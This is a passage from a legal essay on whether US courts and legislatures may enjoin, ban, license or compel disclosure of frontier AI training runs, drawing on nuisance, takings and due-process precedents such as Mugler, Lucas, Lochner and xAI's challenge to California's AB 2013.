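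Ryan's rule weighs probability and harm together, much like Nozick's formula. It would clearly cover the example run, where the harm couldn't be more severe. Ryan didn't specify how low the required probability may fall, so it's unclear whether the rule covers the 1 in 1,000,000 variant.

Deciding whether to grant an order before trial is harder still, because the judge may later turn out to be wrong about the law. In California a judge asks how likely the plaintiffs are to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. The judge Richard Posner put a similar comparison into a formula in 1986. Let P be the chance that the plaintiffs will win at trial, H the harm they would suffer while waiting if the judge refuses the order, and D the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The judge should grant the order if

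P × H > (1 − P) × D.

Suppose waiting for trial would cost the company $10 billion. If each death is valued at $10 million, the expected harm from the example run is $800 trillion, so the judge should stop the run if the plaintiffs have even a 1 in 80,000 chance of winning. In the 1 in 1,000,000 variant, the expected harm is $80 billion, and the plaintiffs would need about a 1 in 9 chance.

The first result is a reason to be a little suspicious of the formula, because if a tiny chance of winning were enough, anyone could obtain an order by alleging a large enough catastrophe. Courts therefore also ask whether the claim has real legal merit and whether there is evidence for the danger. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected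 the case in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm gave them no standing to sue.

AI companies will probably cite that decision, but there are two differences. California's courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing, although the Unfair Competition Law has its own standing requirement. And the physicists who built the collider had published studies explaining why it was safe, whereas several people in charge of building frontier AI have warned that it could be catastrophic.

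### The companies' case and the plaintiffs' answers

The companies can argue from property rights that the order sought is far too broad. Even if an owner has no right to start the example run, a freeze on all new models would also stop a model that only translates menus or reads X-rays, which Honoré's owner has every right to build. The plaintiffs can answer that nobody can reliably identify the dangerous models beforehand, and the companies seem to concede this in their own warnings. But that uncertainty is a better reason for checking models before or during training than for stopping all of them. Florida's request is therefore easier to defend, since OpenAI could continue if it accepted independent safeguards.

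The companies can also argue that an order is unnecessary because OpenAI stopped on its own. But the September pause was its second in three months, so it had evidently started again after the first. The company can end such a pause whenever it is satisfied, and the people in danger have no say.

Another argument, based on the freedom to compete, is that others may build the same models anyway if a judge stops five American companies. But it has never been much of a defence to nuisance that another factory also pollutes, and stopping only some developers can still reduce the risk. If two companies each carry out a run with an independent 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, the combined chance is 1.99 in 100, so stopping one of them removes about half the danger. This reasoning is less convincing if a rival would take more risks because the first company had stopped.

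An order covering all five companies might even help those that want to slow down. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals, and one that agrees with them to pause risks an antitrust suit. Bot Mutiny describes a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Companies that slowed down under a court order would be harder to accuse of conspiring.

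The companies' best argument is probably that judges shouldn't make this decision. President Trump has said the United States won't be "putting on brakes", Congress has so far declined to regulate, and a county judge in Florida has neither the technical staff nor the electoral mandate to set AI policy for the country. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *American Electric Power v Connecticut* (2011), when it rejected several states' nuisance claim against power companies over greenhouse gases. It thought an expert agency was better equipped than individual judges to limit emissions.

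But that decision rested on Congress having given an agency power over those gases. The plaintiffs can say that no agency has comparable power over AI training. They can also cite *Cel-Tech v Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court held that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to condemn what the legislature has permitted, but that failing to forbid an activity is not the same as permitting it. A legislature that dislikes a judge's order can usually change the law, but no one could correct a mistake that kills everyone.

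Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* is by a plaintiff who went to court after AI bills failed early in Hawaii's legislature. Suing after losing in the legislature looks like an attempt to bypass the voters. That objection is fair if a judge has to invent a new rule about superintelligence, but weaker if the judge applies the old rule against endangering the public, which covered gunpowder without a special law.

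If plaintiffs can use the leaders' warnings as evidence to close a company down, its executives also have a reason to keep quiet about danger. Securities law limits what they can hide from investors, but a privately held company could begin the example run in secret and finish it within weeks. A legislature can require companies to report dangerous runs before they start, while a judge has to wait for somebody to find out and sue.

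## Breweries, brickyards and xAI's training data: forbidding a use of property without paying for it

A legislature can ban dangerous training runs without waiting for anyone to sue, but it may have to compensate the companies affected. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". A taking is an act that appropriates property, or restricts it so far that this duty applies. If a ban on the example training run were a taking, the company would still have to obey it, but taxpayers would owe the company money. Calabresi and Melamed described the same arrangement for a smoky factory whose neighbours could stop the smoke if they covered the factory's losses.

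Winning such a case would therefore entitle the company only to compensation, whereas under the property argument nobody may stop the run at all. American courts have usually denied owners even compensation when a law forbids a harmful use of their property. They treat such laws as exercises of the police power, a government's general power to restrict conduct and property for public health, safety and welfare.

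### Gunpowder, wharves and slaughterhouses

The traditional motto of the police power is *salus populi suprema lex* (the people's welfare is the highest law). Cicero wrote it as an instruction to magistrates commanding an army. Taken literally, it would let a government do anything it thought good for the public, so it is as vague about the limits of government as *sic utere tuo* is about the limits of ownership. Early American lawyers used the two maxims together and worked out the details separately for each danger.

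Gunpowder was among the first of these dangers. In 1784 New York limited people in the built-up part of the city to 28 pounds of it, divided among four jugs or canisters, and anyone who kept more forfeited the powder. The limit applied however careful the owner was, so it was much easier to enforce than the law of nuisance, which did not cover the Brooklyn barrels in *People v Sands*. In *Brown v Maryland* (1827), Chief Justice John Marshall gave the removal of gunpowder as an example of the police power.

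In *Commonwealth v Alger* (1851), Massachusetts's highest court explained why a legislature may draw a line like this. The state had fixed a boundary in Boston harbour beyond which nobody could build. Cyrus Alger, an iron founder, built a wharf across it on tidal flats that he owned, and the court upheld his conviction without finding that the wharf had obstructed any ship. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw wrote that every owner, "however absolute and unqualified may be his title", holds property on the understanding that the law may regulate its use to protect others. He added that people need a definite rule they can know in advance, so that a manufacturer, for example, knows how near to houses he may build before he spends his money.

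This is a partial answer to Nozick, who could find no principled point at which a risk becomes too high. On Shaw's reasoning, a legislature may pick a somewhat arbitrary point because everyone is better off with a known one. California picked one in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. But a fixed line also catches people like Alger, who may have done no harm. A believer in natural rights could fairly object that the line's convenience doesn't show that Alger wronged anyone.

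The *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873) concerned a different problem, a health law that created a monopoly. Louisiana had given one company the exclusive right to run slaughterhouses in and around New Orleans for 25 years, and every other butcher had to pay to use its premises. The US Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four, partly because states had long kept slaughtering away from crowded places. In dissent, Justice Stephen Field accepted that Louisiana could move the trade out of the city and inspect the animals, but he thought public health didn't require giving one company the whole business.

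Field's distinction is useful for AI. A law that forbids everyone to carry out the example run is like moving the slaughterhouses. A law that lets one favoured laboratory carry it out would resemble the monopoly and leave the public in just as much danger. Opponents of AI regulation who worry about officials protecting established companies have a good objection to the second law, but not to the first. A majority of the Court later shared, for a time, Field's concern for the freedom to trade, most famously in *Lochner v New York* (1905).

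The historian William Novak collected hundreds of such cases in *The People's Welfare* (1996), which argues that property in nineteenth-century America was never unregulated. Towns controlled wooden buildings, markets, burials and much else, usually without paying anyone. In the 1760s, for example, New York City leased land to a congregation for a church and cemetery and promised not to disturb it. After houses had surrounded the site, the city banned burials in that part of Manhattan. The congregation lost its case in 1826, when the court held that the city could not bargain away its power to protect public health.

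Harry Scheiber, another legal historian, reviewed Novak's book in 1997 and objected that it made the tradition look too unified and gave too little attention to the rival doctrine that courts should protect existing property rights. In *Wynehamer v People* (1856), for example, New York's highest court struck down a prohibition law because it destroyed the value of liquor that people already lawfully owned.

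A libertarian could also accept Novak's history and conclude only that early American governments routinely violated property rights. But the history weakens ALEC's appeal to state constitutions in support of a right to compute, because people living under early state constitutions were subject to limits on how much gunpowder they could keep at home.

### A brewery, a brickyard and some cedar trees

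Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when brewing was legal. Kansas then banned the making and sale of alcoholic drink except for purposes such as medicine. The brewery was worth $10,000 for making beer and no more than $2,500 for anything else, so the ban destroyed at least three quarters of its value. In *Mugler v Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him no compensation.

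Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that Kansas had not taken the brewery for public use, because Mugler still owned the building and could use it for any lawful purpose. Kansas had also never promised him that the law would stay the same. Harlan thought a government would lose much of its power to protect people if it had to compensate every owner it stopped from injuring the community.

The word "injuring" is the weak point, because beer hurts other people mostly through what drinkers choose to do. The Court largely left the question to the legislature. The example run doesn't raise this difficulty.

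J. C. Hadacheck lost more. He bought eight acres outside Los Angeles for their bed of good clay, and put up kilns and machinery to make bricks. The city later annexed the area and banned brickmaking there after neighbours complained of smoke and dust. By his account, the land was worth about $800,000 as a brickyard and no more than $60,000 for other purposes, a loss of more than 92%. In *Hadacheck v Sebastian* (1915), the Court upheld the ban and his conviction for breaking it. Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that "there must be progress" and that private interests in its way must yield.

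Hadacheck is easy to sympathise with because he was there first. If the whole neighbourhood gained from closing his brickyard, it seems unfair for him to bear nearly all of the cost. A company planning the example run, by contrast, was not there before the people it endangers.

*Miller v Schoene* (1928) went further, because the owners had done nothing but own trees. Cedar rust is a fungus that spends part of its life on red cedars, which it hardly harms, and part on apple trees, where it ruins the fruit and leaves. Apples were a major business in Virginia, so the state ordered owners to cut down infected cedars near orchards. The owners in this case received $100 towards the cost of felling and could keep the wood, but got nothing for the standing trees or the fall in their land's value.

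Justice Harlan Stone saw no need to decide whether the cedars were a nuisance. The fungus needed both kinds of tree, so if Virginia had done nothing, it would have been choosing to let the apple trees suffer. He held that when a state can't save both kinds of property, it may destroy the less valuable one to save the other. This is a stronger power than an opponent of the example run needs. It is also more dangerous to owners, because a legislature could use the same reasoning to ruin any small industry that got in the way of a bigger one, which may one day be the AI industry.

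### When a restriction goes too far

The Court had already found a limit in *Pennsylvania Coal v Mahon* (1922). In 1878 the Pennsylvania Coal Company sold the surface of some land but kept the coal underneath, and the buyer accepted the risk that mining would make the ground sink. In 1921 Pennsylvania forbade mining that would make houses sink. When the company told the Mahons, who now owned the house above, that it was about to mine there, they sued to stop it. The Court sided with the company. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that government may regulate property to some extent, but "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking".

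Holmes didn't say how far a regulation could go before it became a taking, but he gave two reasons why this one went too far. The law made the coal almost worthless to its owner, and it gave the Mahons a protection that the first buyer had chosen not to pay for. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the company still owned the coal in the ground and was merely forbidden to use it dangerously.

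The 1878 deed makes *Mahon* relevant to the neighbours variant. Suppose the company pays each of the five neighbours $100,000, they sign away their right to object, and the state then forbids the run. The company could argue, as the coal company did, that the state was giving back something the neighbours had sold. But Holmes thought a warning was enough to protect the Mahons' lives, because they could leave the house before it sank. Requiring the state to pay whenever it overrides a bargain in which people accept a chance of being killed would go well beyond that reasoning. In 1987 the Court upheld a similar Pennsylvania mining law by five votes to four, partly because the companies had to leave less than 2% of their coal in the ground.

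Courts now decide most cases using factors from *Penn Central v New York City* (1978), in which the railway that owned Grand Central Terminal wanted to build a 55-storey tower above the station and the city refused because the station was a landmark. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that a court considers how much value the owner lost, whether the law upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether the government's action had the "character" of an ordinary seizure. Musser admits that the meaning of the last factor is "often mysterious". The railway lost because it could still run the station at a profit and could transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

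The Court made a stricter rule for total losses in *Lucas v South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and a law passed two years later stopped him from building houses on them. The trial court found that this made the lots worthless. Justice Antonin Scalia held that when a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land, the government must pay the owner, unless the state's existing property and nuisance law already forbade the use.

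Scalia distrusted the old harmful-use reasoning because almost any rule can be described as either preventing a harm or providing a benefit. A ban on beach houses could be said to protect the dunes or to give the public a nature reserve at Lucas's expense. South Carolina could not show that houses on the lots would have been a nuisance. It eventually bought the lots from Lucas for about $1.5 million, then sold them to be built on. The state apparently valued keeping the lots empty less once it had to pay for it, which is a fair argument for making governments pay more often.

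But Scalia's exception fits the example run well. He wrote that if the state discovered that a nuclear power plant sat on an earthquake fault and ordered its removal, it would owe the owner nothing, even if the land had no other productive use. For Scalia, then, an owner could have no right to impose a serious enough risk, even if the plant had not hurt anybody and might never do so, and the state could act on what it had only just learned.

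He also wrote that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless, at least if they use it for sale or manufacture. Chips are goods, so although this passage doesn't settle every claim about them, a company with a warehouse full of banned processors would have a harder case than Lucas did.

### xAI and California's training-data law

The leading takings case about AI so far concerns the disclosure of training data. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who supplied the data, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law applies to models released since the start of 2022. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on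 29 December 2025 and the next day posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no secrets.

AB 2013 does not forbid any training run, and xAI may keep and use all its data, so the company would lose only secrecy. But xAI argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that secrecy is the whole value of a trade secret, so forced disclosure takes all of it. In its example, many developers might collect rulings from court websites while a few find better legal data elsewhere, and if those few had to name their sources, rivals would copy them at once.

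The argument rests on *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property, which the government must pay for if it takes. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides. The agency could then use the data in approving competitors' products and could publish some of it. The Court held that whether this was a taking depended on what the law guaranteed when a company submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed secrecy for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so using or publishing that data could require payment. Companies that submitted data after 1978 knew the new rules and had no such claim.

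According to Musser, only one court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients. One judge in the majority thought that publication would destroy the secret completely, while the other applied the *Penn Central* factors. The decision shows that the maker of a dangerous product can still have trade secrets worth protecting.

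On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction that would have stopped California from enforcing AB 2013 against the company during the case. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he agreed that xAI could sue, because it had disclosed only part of what the law might require and California had not ruled out acting against it. But he found that the company had not identified a secret. xAI said that datasets differ between companies and that the differences matter, but it did not allege that its own datasets were unusual in source or size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

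Bernal accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), so he did not decide that AI companies have no property in such information or that California may publish it without paying. He decided that xAI needed to argue about itself rather than the industry as a whole. Courts regularly let companies file details of their secrets under seal, so a company can usually make that kind of argument without describing its secrets in public.

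OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted rather general summaries. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought that if California accepted them, xAI would have to show why its own summary would reveal more. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, similarly argued that a company with a clever filtering method, for example, can say that it filters its data without saying how.

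The strongest part of xAI's claim concerns models it released before the law existed. A company can avoid a new condition by staying out of California, but it can't undo a release it made in 2023. xAI says it had no reason to expect the rule when it started work that year. Hattingh answers that AI regulation was so new then that nobody could reasonably assume no rules would follow.

This answer contrasts with the reasoning in a 2025 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court hearing xAI's case. The court upheld an Oregon law that lets the state publish drug companies' pricing secrets when it thinks the public interest requires it. According to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) by PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, the judges held that companies in a "highly regulated" industry can't reasonably expect to keep such secrets. If drug makers should expect disclosure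 because their industry has many rules, and AI companies should expect it because theirs has few, it is hard to think of a company that could rely on secrecy. Some companies must be able to, and the clearest case is one where the government has promised confidentiality, as in *Monsanto*.

The Supreme Court has asked the federal government whether to hear the Oregon case, as Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports. xAI has filed a brief supporting the drug makers' request.

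xAI did slightly better with free speech. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that it would win its claim that California was compelling it to speak. The company wanted strict scrutiny, the demanding test under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The judge applied an easier test because the summaries probably count as commercial speech, which helps customers compare products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) calls the summary the equivalent of an ingredient label. Bernal also thought it too early to accept xAI's third claim, that the law is too vague to follow.

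The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Bernal has paused the rest of the case during the appeal, and developers must still publish their summaries. Winning the appeal would give xAI only temporary relief, but a broad ruling on speech could threaten other disclosure laws, including ones about safety. The takings claim is less likely to threaten those laws.

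### Whether the public would have to pay to stop or inspect a training run

A ban on the example run would leave the company with its cluster. Suppose the machines are worth $10 billion, or $9 billion if limited to safer work. The company would lose a tenth of their value, whereas Hadacheck lost more than nine tenths of the value of his land. The company would prefer to measure its loss by the enormous profits it hoped to make from the model, but courts give such profits little weight. In *Andrus v Allard* (1979), dealers in Native American artefacts made with eagle feathers received no compensation when federal law stopped them from selling their stock, because they could still keep it, give it away or charge people to look at it.

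The public would therefore almost certainly owe nothing for the ban. Even if the cluster were useless for any other purpose, the government could rely on Scalia's nuclear plant example. The run is much less clearly a nuisance in the 1 in 1,000,000 variant, but the government wouldn't need to prove that it was one. Takings law allows many restrictions on harmless uses, such as building a tower over Grand Central, as long as the owner keeps enough of the property's value. Because regulators can't measure the risk of a real run, this makes bans easier for them to impose, which should worry owners.

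The company would have a better argument for compensation if the government ordered it to delete a half-trained model that had already cost $1 billion, because the model would be a total loss even though the company kept the cluster. The nearest precedent is Virginia's cedars, whose owners got only their felling costs. Courts have also refused payment for some property destroyed in emergencies. The US Army blew up oil depots in Manila in 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court later held that the oil companies were owed nothing. A 1 in 100 chance that a model would kill everyone would be at least as good a reason to destroy it without payment.

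A two-year pause on all frontier training is a harder case, because it would stop safe runs along with dangerous ones. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that barring landowners around Lake Tahoe from building anything for 32 months was not automatically a taking. A court had to weigh the *Penn Central* factors to decide whether it was one. The Supreme Court added that a halt of more than a year might deserve special suspicion.

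The pause would cost more than a similar halt to building, because chips lose their value within a few years, while land is still there when the halt ends. If a $10 billion cluster lasts five years, two idle years cost $4 billion. But the company could still use the cluster to run its existing models or rent it to scientists, and if that brought in $3 billion, the loss would fall to $1 billion. The company would not fall behind its rivals, since they would be under the same pause, and its staff would also be safer. A company whose own leaders had called for a slowdown could not easily claim that the pause surprised it.

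In 1942 the US government closed most of the country's gold mines so that miners would dig copper instead. The mines stayed shut for almost three years, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that their owners were owed nothing, because the government had neither occupied the mines nor used them. The government did have to pay when it took over a coal mine to prevent a strike. So it would probably owe nothing for merely pausing AI training, but it would owe rent if it used the idle chips for its own research. A small firm might still win some compensation if the pause left its machines with no other use, or if officials kept renewing the pause. Other countries' law may differ from America's. Germany's constitutional court, for example, required some compensation when the country closed its nuclear plants early.

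Compulsory disclosure of safety tests is the measure that costs a company the least, but also the one for which the government is most likely to owe payment. Whether it does depends largely on who sees the results. If only a regulator sees them and must keep them confidential, the trade secret survives and the government probably owes nothing. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish information about how they handle catastrophic risks, but lets them redact trade secrets. Such provisions, which Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve", protect the government from takings claims, though a company might also use them to hide embarrassing information.

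Publishing full test reports is riskier for the government. A report might describe how the company trained the model or got past its safeguards, and a rival could use those details. If officials had promised to keep earlier reports secret, then under *Monsanto* the government would probably have to pay the company for publishing them. For future reports, it could probably avoid paying by clearly warning companies that the public may see them, though some scholars think that government can't make a licence depend on giving up property. Musser recommends adding a procedure for claiming compensation, as in *Monsanto*, where companies had to go to arbitration first. The Massachusetts tobacco law had no such procedure, and a court struck down the whole statute.

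The government could also point to *Horne v Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that it had to pay for raisins it required growers to hand over. Officials had cited *Monsanto* to argue that growers accepted this condition by choosing to sell raisins. Chief Justice John Roberts replied, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." He distinguished a condition on selling ordinary food from a rule that sellers of hazardous substances disclose information about the hazards. That distinction would help the government, because a model that might kill everyone is much closer to a hazardous substance than to ordinary food.

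A company that published a bad test result might lose far more from frightened customers than from rivals who learned its methods, but it could not claim compensation for the lost customers. The Court explained in a footnote to *Monsanto* that a trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it. If sales fall because the public has learned that a product is harmful, the company loses money because buyers value the product less, which is not a taking of a trade secret.

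## Lochner v New York and the weak protection of business freedom in US constitutional law

A company that wins a takings case gets money but still has to stop. To go ahead with the example training run, it would need a court to strike down the ban. It could invoke the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law", or the similar clause in the Fifth Amendment that binds the federal government. For about forty years, until 1937, the US Supreme Court held that these clauses protected the freedom to make contracts, and it struck down some business regulations it thought unreasonable. American law has never supported premise 2 of the property argument, that owners may use what they own as they choose, more strongly than it did then.

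### A baker's sixty-hour week

Joseph Lochner owned a bakery in Utica, New York. State law forbade bakery employees to work more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week, even if they wanted the extra pay, and made no exception for emergencies. Lochner let an employee work longer, and a court fined him $50 for his second offence. In *Lochner v New York* (1905), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four.

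Justice Rufus Peckham wrote for the majority that the right to buy and sell labour is part of the liberty the Constitution protects. A state could limit it under the police power, but only if it had fair grounds to see a "material danger to the public health" or to the workers' own health. Peckham saw no such grounds. He thought bakers could look after themselves as well as anyone else, and that customers would get clean bread however long the bakers worked. If a slight risk to health were enough, he argued, the state could also limit the hours of bank clerks, because they work in offices that get little sun.

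But Peckham wrote that the statute's other rules "may be wise and valid". They regulated drains and washrooms, required ceilings at least eight feet high, kept animals other than cats out of rooms where bakers stored flour, and let inspectors order alterations. He also left standing earlier decisions upholding an eight-hour day for miners and compulsory vaccination. So even the judges who did most for economic liberty accepted some regulation of how Lochner ran his bakery.

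Justice John Marshall Harlan, who had written the *Mugler* decision against the Kansas brewer, thought the majority had ignored the evidence. He quoted medical writers who reported that flour dust inflamed bakers' lungs, that heat and night work weakened them, and that they seldom lived past fifty. He thought the legislature should decide the question because it left "room for debate", though he didn't claim that the evidence proved the legislature right.

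Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented separately and hardly mentioned bakers' health. He accused the majority of deciding the case on an economic theory that much of the country rejected. The Fourteenth Amendment, he wrote, "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", a book arguing that people should be free to do anything that leaves others equally free. Holmes noted that states had long banned lotteries and limited interest on loans, which also interfered with freedom of contract.

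### How the Court abandoned liberty of contract

During the Depression, New York tried to save its dairy farmers by fixing the retail price of milk at nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents, in effect giving the bread away. In *Nebbia v New York* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It held that due process requires only that a law not be arbitrary and that it have a real and substantial relation to its aim. The majority also rejected premise 2 almost word for word, writing that government could not exist if a citizen could at will "use his property to the detriment of his fellows".

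Three years later the Court upheld a minimum wage for women in *West Coast Hotel v Parrish* (1937), again by five to four. Elsie Parrish, a chambermaid, had sued her employer for the difference between her pay and the legal minimum of $14.50 for a 48-hour week. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Constitution "does not speak of freedom of contract" and that the liberty it protects is compatible with reasonable regulation in the community's interest. The Court overruled a 1923 decision that had struck down a similar law.

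*United States v Carolene Products* (1938) concerned Milnut, a mixture of skimmed milk and coconut oil that Congress had banned from interstate trade. Justice Harlan Stone held that judges should presume that facts exist to support an ordinary economic law. A company may still offer evidence that the law has no rational basis, but if the question is "at least debatable", Congress decides. The Court had now adopted the position that Justice John Marshall Harlan took in his *Lochner* dissent.

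In a footnote, Stone suggested that this presumption might be weaker in some cases, such as when a law appears to violate a specific prohibition in the Bill of Rights or is directed at religious or racial minorities. The Bill of Rights specifically protects freedom of speech but not the freedom to run a business, and this difference still shapes how companies argue their cases.

### Spectacles and imaginary reasons

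Under the resulting test, called rational basis review, a law passes if it could reasonably serve a legitimate purpose. *Williamson v Lee Optical* (1955) shows how easily a law can pass. Oklahoma barred opticians, who make and fit glasses, from putting a customer's old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist. A lower court had found the rule pointless, since an optician could measure the strength of a lens even from a broken piece.

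Justice William Douglas conceded that the rule might be "needless" and "wasteful" in many cases, but he suggested reasons the legislature might have had for it. The legislature might have concluded that prescriptions contain instructions important for fitting the glasses often enough to justify requiring one every time. Or it might have thought eye examinations so useful for detecting disease that every change of frames should involve an expert. The second reason fits the law badly, because an optician with an old prescription on file could use it without a new examination. Douglas replied that a law need not be completely consistent with its aims.

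The opticians also complained that shops could sell ready-made glasses without a prescription. The Court answered that a legislature may deal with a problem one part at a time. In a passage quoted by Open Casebook, Douglas told people who disliked such laws to "resort to the polls, not to the courts".

*Williamson v. Lee Optical*, by the Institute for Justice, which represents small businesses in court, argues that there was no evidence of a problem for the law to solve and that the judges overlooked who stood to gain from it. This criticism is fair, because opticians could show that the rule did no good in practice and still lose to a reason that no legislator had given.

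### Coffins, eyebrows and electric cars

Some judges still strike down laws whose only purpose is to protect established businesses from competition. Tennessee allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell coffins, and a licence took two years of training. Students at the state's one accredited mortuary school said that no more than 5% of the course concerned coffins and urns. In *Craigmiles v Giles* (2002), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for two independent coffin shops and struck down the rule.

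Tennessee claimed to be protecting public health from leaking coffins, but it let people bury a body in a homemade coffin or in none at all. There was no evidence that funeral directors' coffins were safer, and they were more expensive, with mark-ups of 250 to 600%. The judges added that Tennessee could prevent fraud by applying its fraud rules directly to coffin shops. The Fifth Circuit reached a similar result in *St. Joseph Abbey v Castille* (2013), after Louisiana tried to stop Benedictine monks from selling the plain wooden coffins they made.

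The Tenth Circuit disagreed in *Powers v Harris* (2004). Oklahoma required coffin sellers to have an embalming room, even if they sold only over the internet. Reason's *Coffin Break* (2005) reports that the judges held that "intrastate economic protectionism constitutes a legitimate state interest" and didn't try to show that the rule helped customers. So whether a state may restrict competition just to protect a business can depend on which court hears the case.

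Protection is weak even in the Fifth Circuit, as its most recent important decision shows. Texas forbids car manufacturers to sell directly to the public, and the electric car maker Lucid wanted to sell its cars at its own showroom in Plano. In *Lucid Group USA v Johnston*, decided on 4 September 2026, the court upheld the ban because Texas could rationally want to stop manufacturers from also controlling retail sales. It held that Lucid had to disprove "every conceivable basis" for the law.

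Two of the three judges plainly disliked this result. Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the court's opinion and a separate one explaining his doubts about it. States passed these bans because the big manufacturers had exploited their own franchised dealers, and Lucid has none. Higginbotham thought the ban merely protected other companies' dealers from a competitor, but a 2024 decision about Tesla bound him to uphold it.

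State constitutions can protect businesses better than the federal Constitution does. In *Patel v Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation* (2015), the Texas Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a rule requiring 750 hours of training for people who shape eyebrows with cotton thread. As many as 320 of those hours had nothing to do with threading. Under the court's test, a law can fail if its real effect on the person challenging it is so burdensome, given the law's purpose, that it is oppressive. A state legislature can also restore a stricter test by statute, as Montana did in its Right to Compute Act. But neither a state constitution nor a state statute can block a valid federal law.

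### The dispute over Lochner

For decades most American lawyers regarded *Lochner* as a disgrace. The legal historian David Bernstein argues in *Rehabilitating Lochner* (2011) that its reputation is undeserved. On his account, a bakers' union and large bakeries that already kept shorter hours supported the hours law, which threatened small bakeries run by immigrants. Bernstein also notes that the Court upheld most of the regulations it reviewed in this period, and that liberty of contract and property sometimes helped people with little political power. In 1917, for example, the Court used the same clause to strike down a Louisville ordinance that enforced racial segregation in housing.

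Randy Barnett, whose definition of an overt act Rothbard borrowed, goes further in *Restoring the Lost Constitution* (2004). He proposes a "presumption of liberty", which would reverse the burden of proof in *Lee Optical* by requiring government to show that each restriction is necessary and proper. But he would let states prohibit wrongful acts, and regulate rightful ones to protect other people's rights, so his presumption would do little to protect the example run.

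Cass Sunstein criticises the decision on different grounds in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). He argues that the Court wrongly treated the existing law of property and contract as natural, and so required a special justification for changing it, even though governments make and enforce that law too. Sunstein finds the better view in *West Coast Hotel*, where Hughes wrote that when employers pay less than a living wage, taxpayers make up the difference and in effect subsidise the employers. An AI company that is allowed to endanger people without compensating them arguably receives a similar subsidy.

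Sunstein's argument undermines the idea that an unregulated training run is the neutral starting point. It doesn't show that any particular regulation is good, and someone could accept the argument and still want judges to protect coffin sellers.

Other critics are more concerned with whether judges or legislatures should decide. James Bradley Thayer, a law professor whose work influenced Holmes, argued in 1893 that judges should strike down a law only when its unconstitutionality is beyond reasonable doubt. Judges know little about bakeries or milk markets, and voters can't remove federal judges who get the economics wrong. Bernstein and Barnett can answer that voters rarely notice rules about coffins, which funeral directors follow closely. Thayer's argument is more persuasive for AI, because voters follow it closely and no small trade could regulate it unnoticed.

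### A licence to train frontier models

Suppose Congress required a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's SB 53. A company could get the licence only after outside experts had judged the risk of the training run acceptable.

Under rational basis review, this law would almost certainly stand, because Congress might think that some large models are dangerous and that experts can identify some of them beforehand. It wouldn't matter if 99 out of 100 licensed runs would have been harmless anyway. Nor would it matter if a few dangerous models fell below the threshold, since Oklahoma was allowed to regulate opticians while exempting ready-made glasses. The company would have to disprove every conceivable reason for the law, including several that its own leaders had given publicly.

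Rational basis review would also uphold silly licensing requirements. If Congress required an accountant to approve every training run, a judge could uphold the law by supposing that Congress thought accountants were good at noticing careless records. Surviving this review is therefore little evidence that a law makes anyone safer.

Peckham's standard is more demanding, but a safety licence would probably pass it too. He objected to the hours law because he thought long hours did not harm the public or seriously harm the bakers. The example run endangers everyone, and most people have no contract with the company. Forbidding it is much more like requiring drains in a bakery than limiting bakers' hours.

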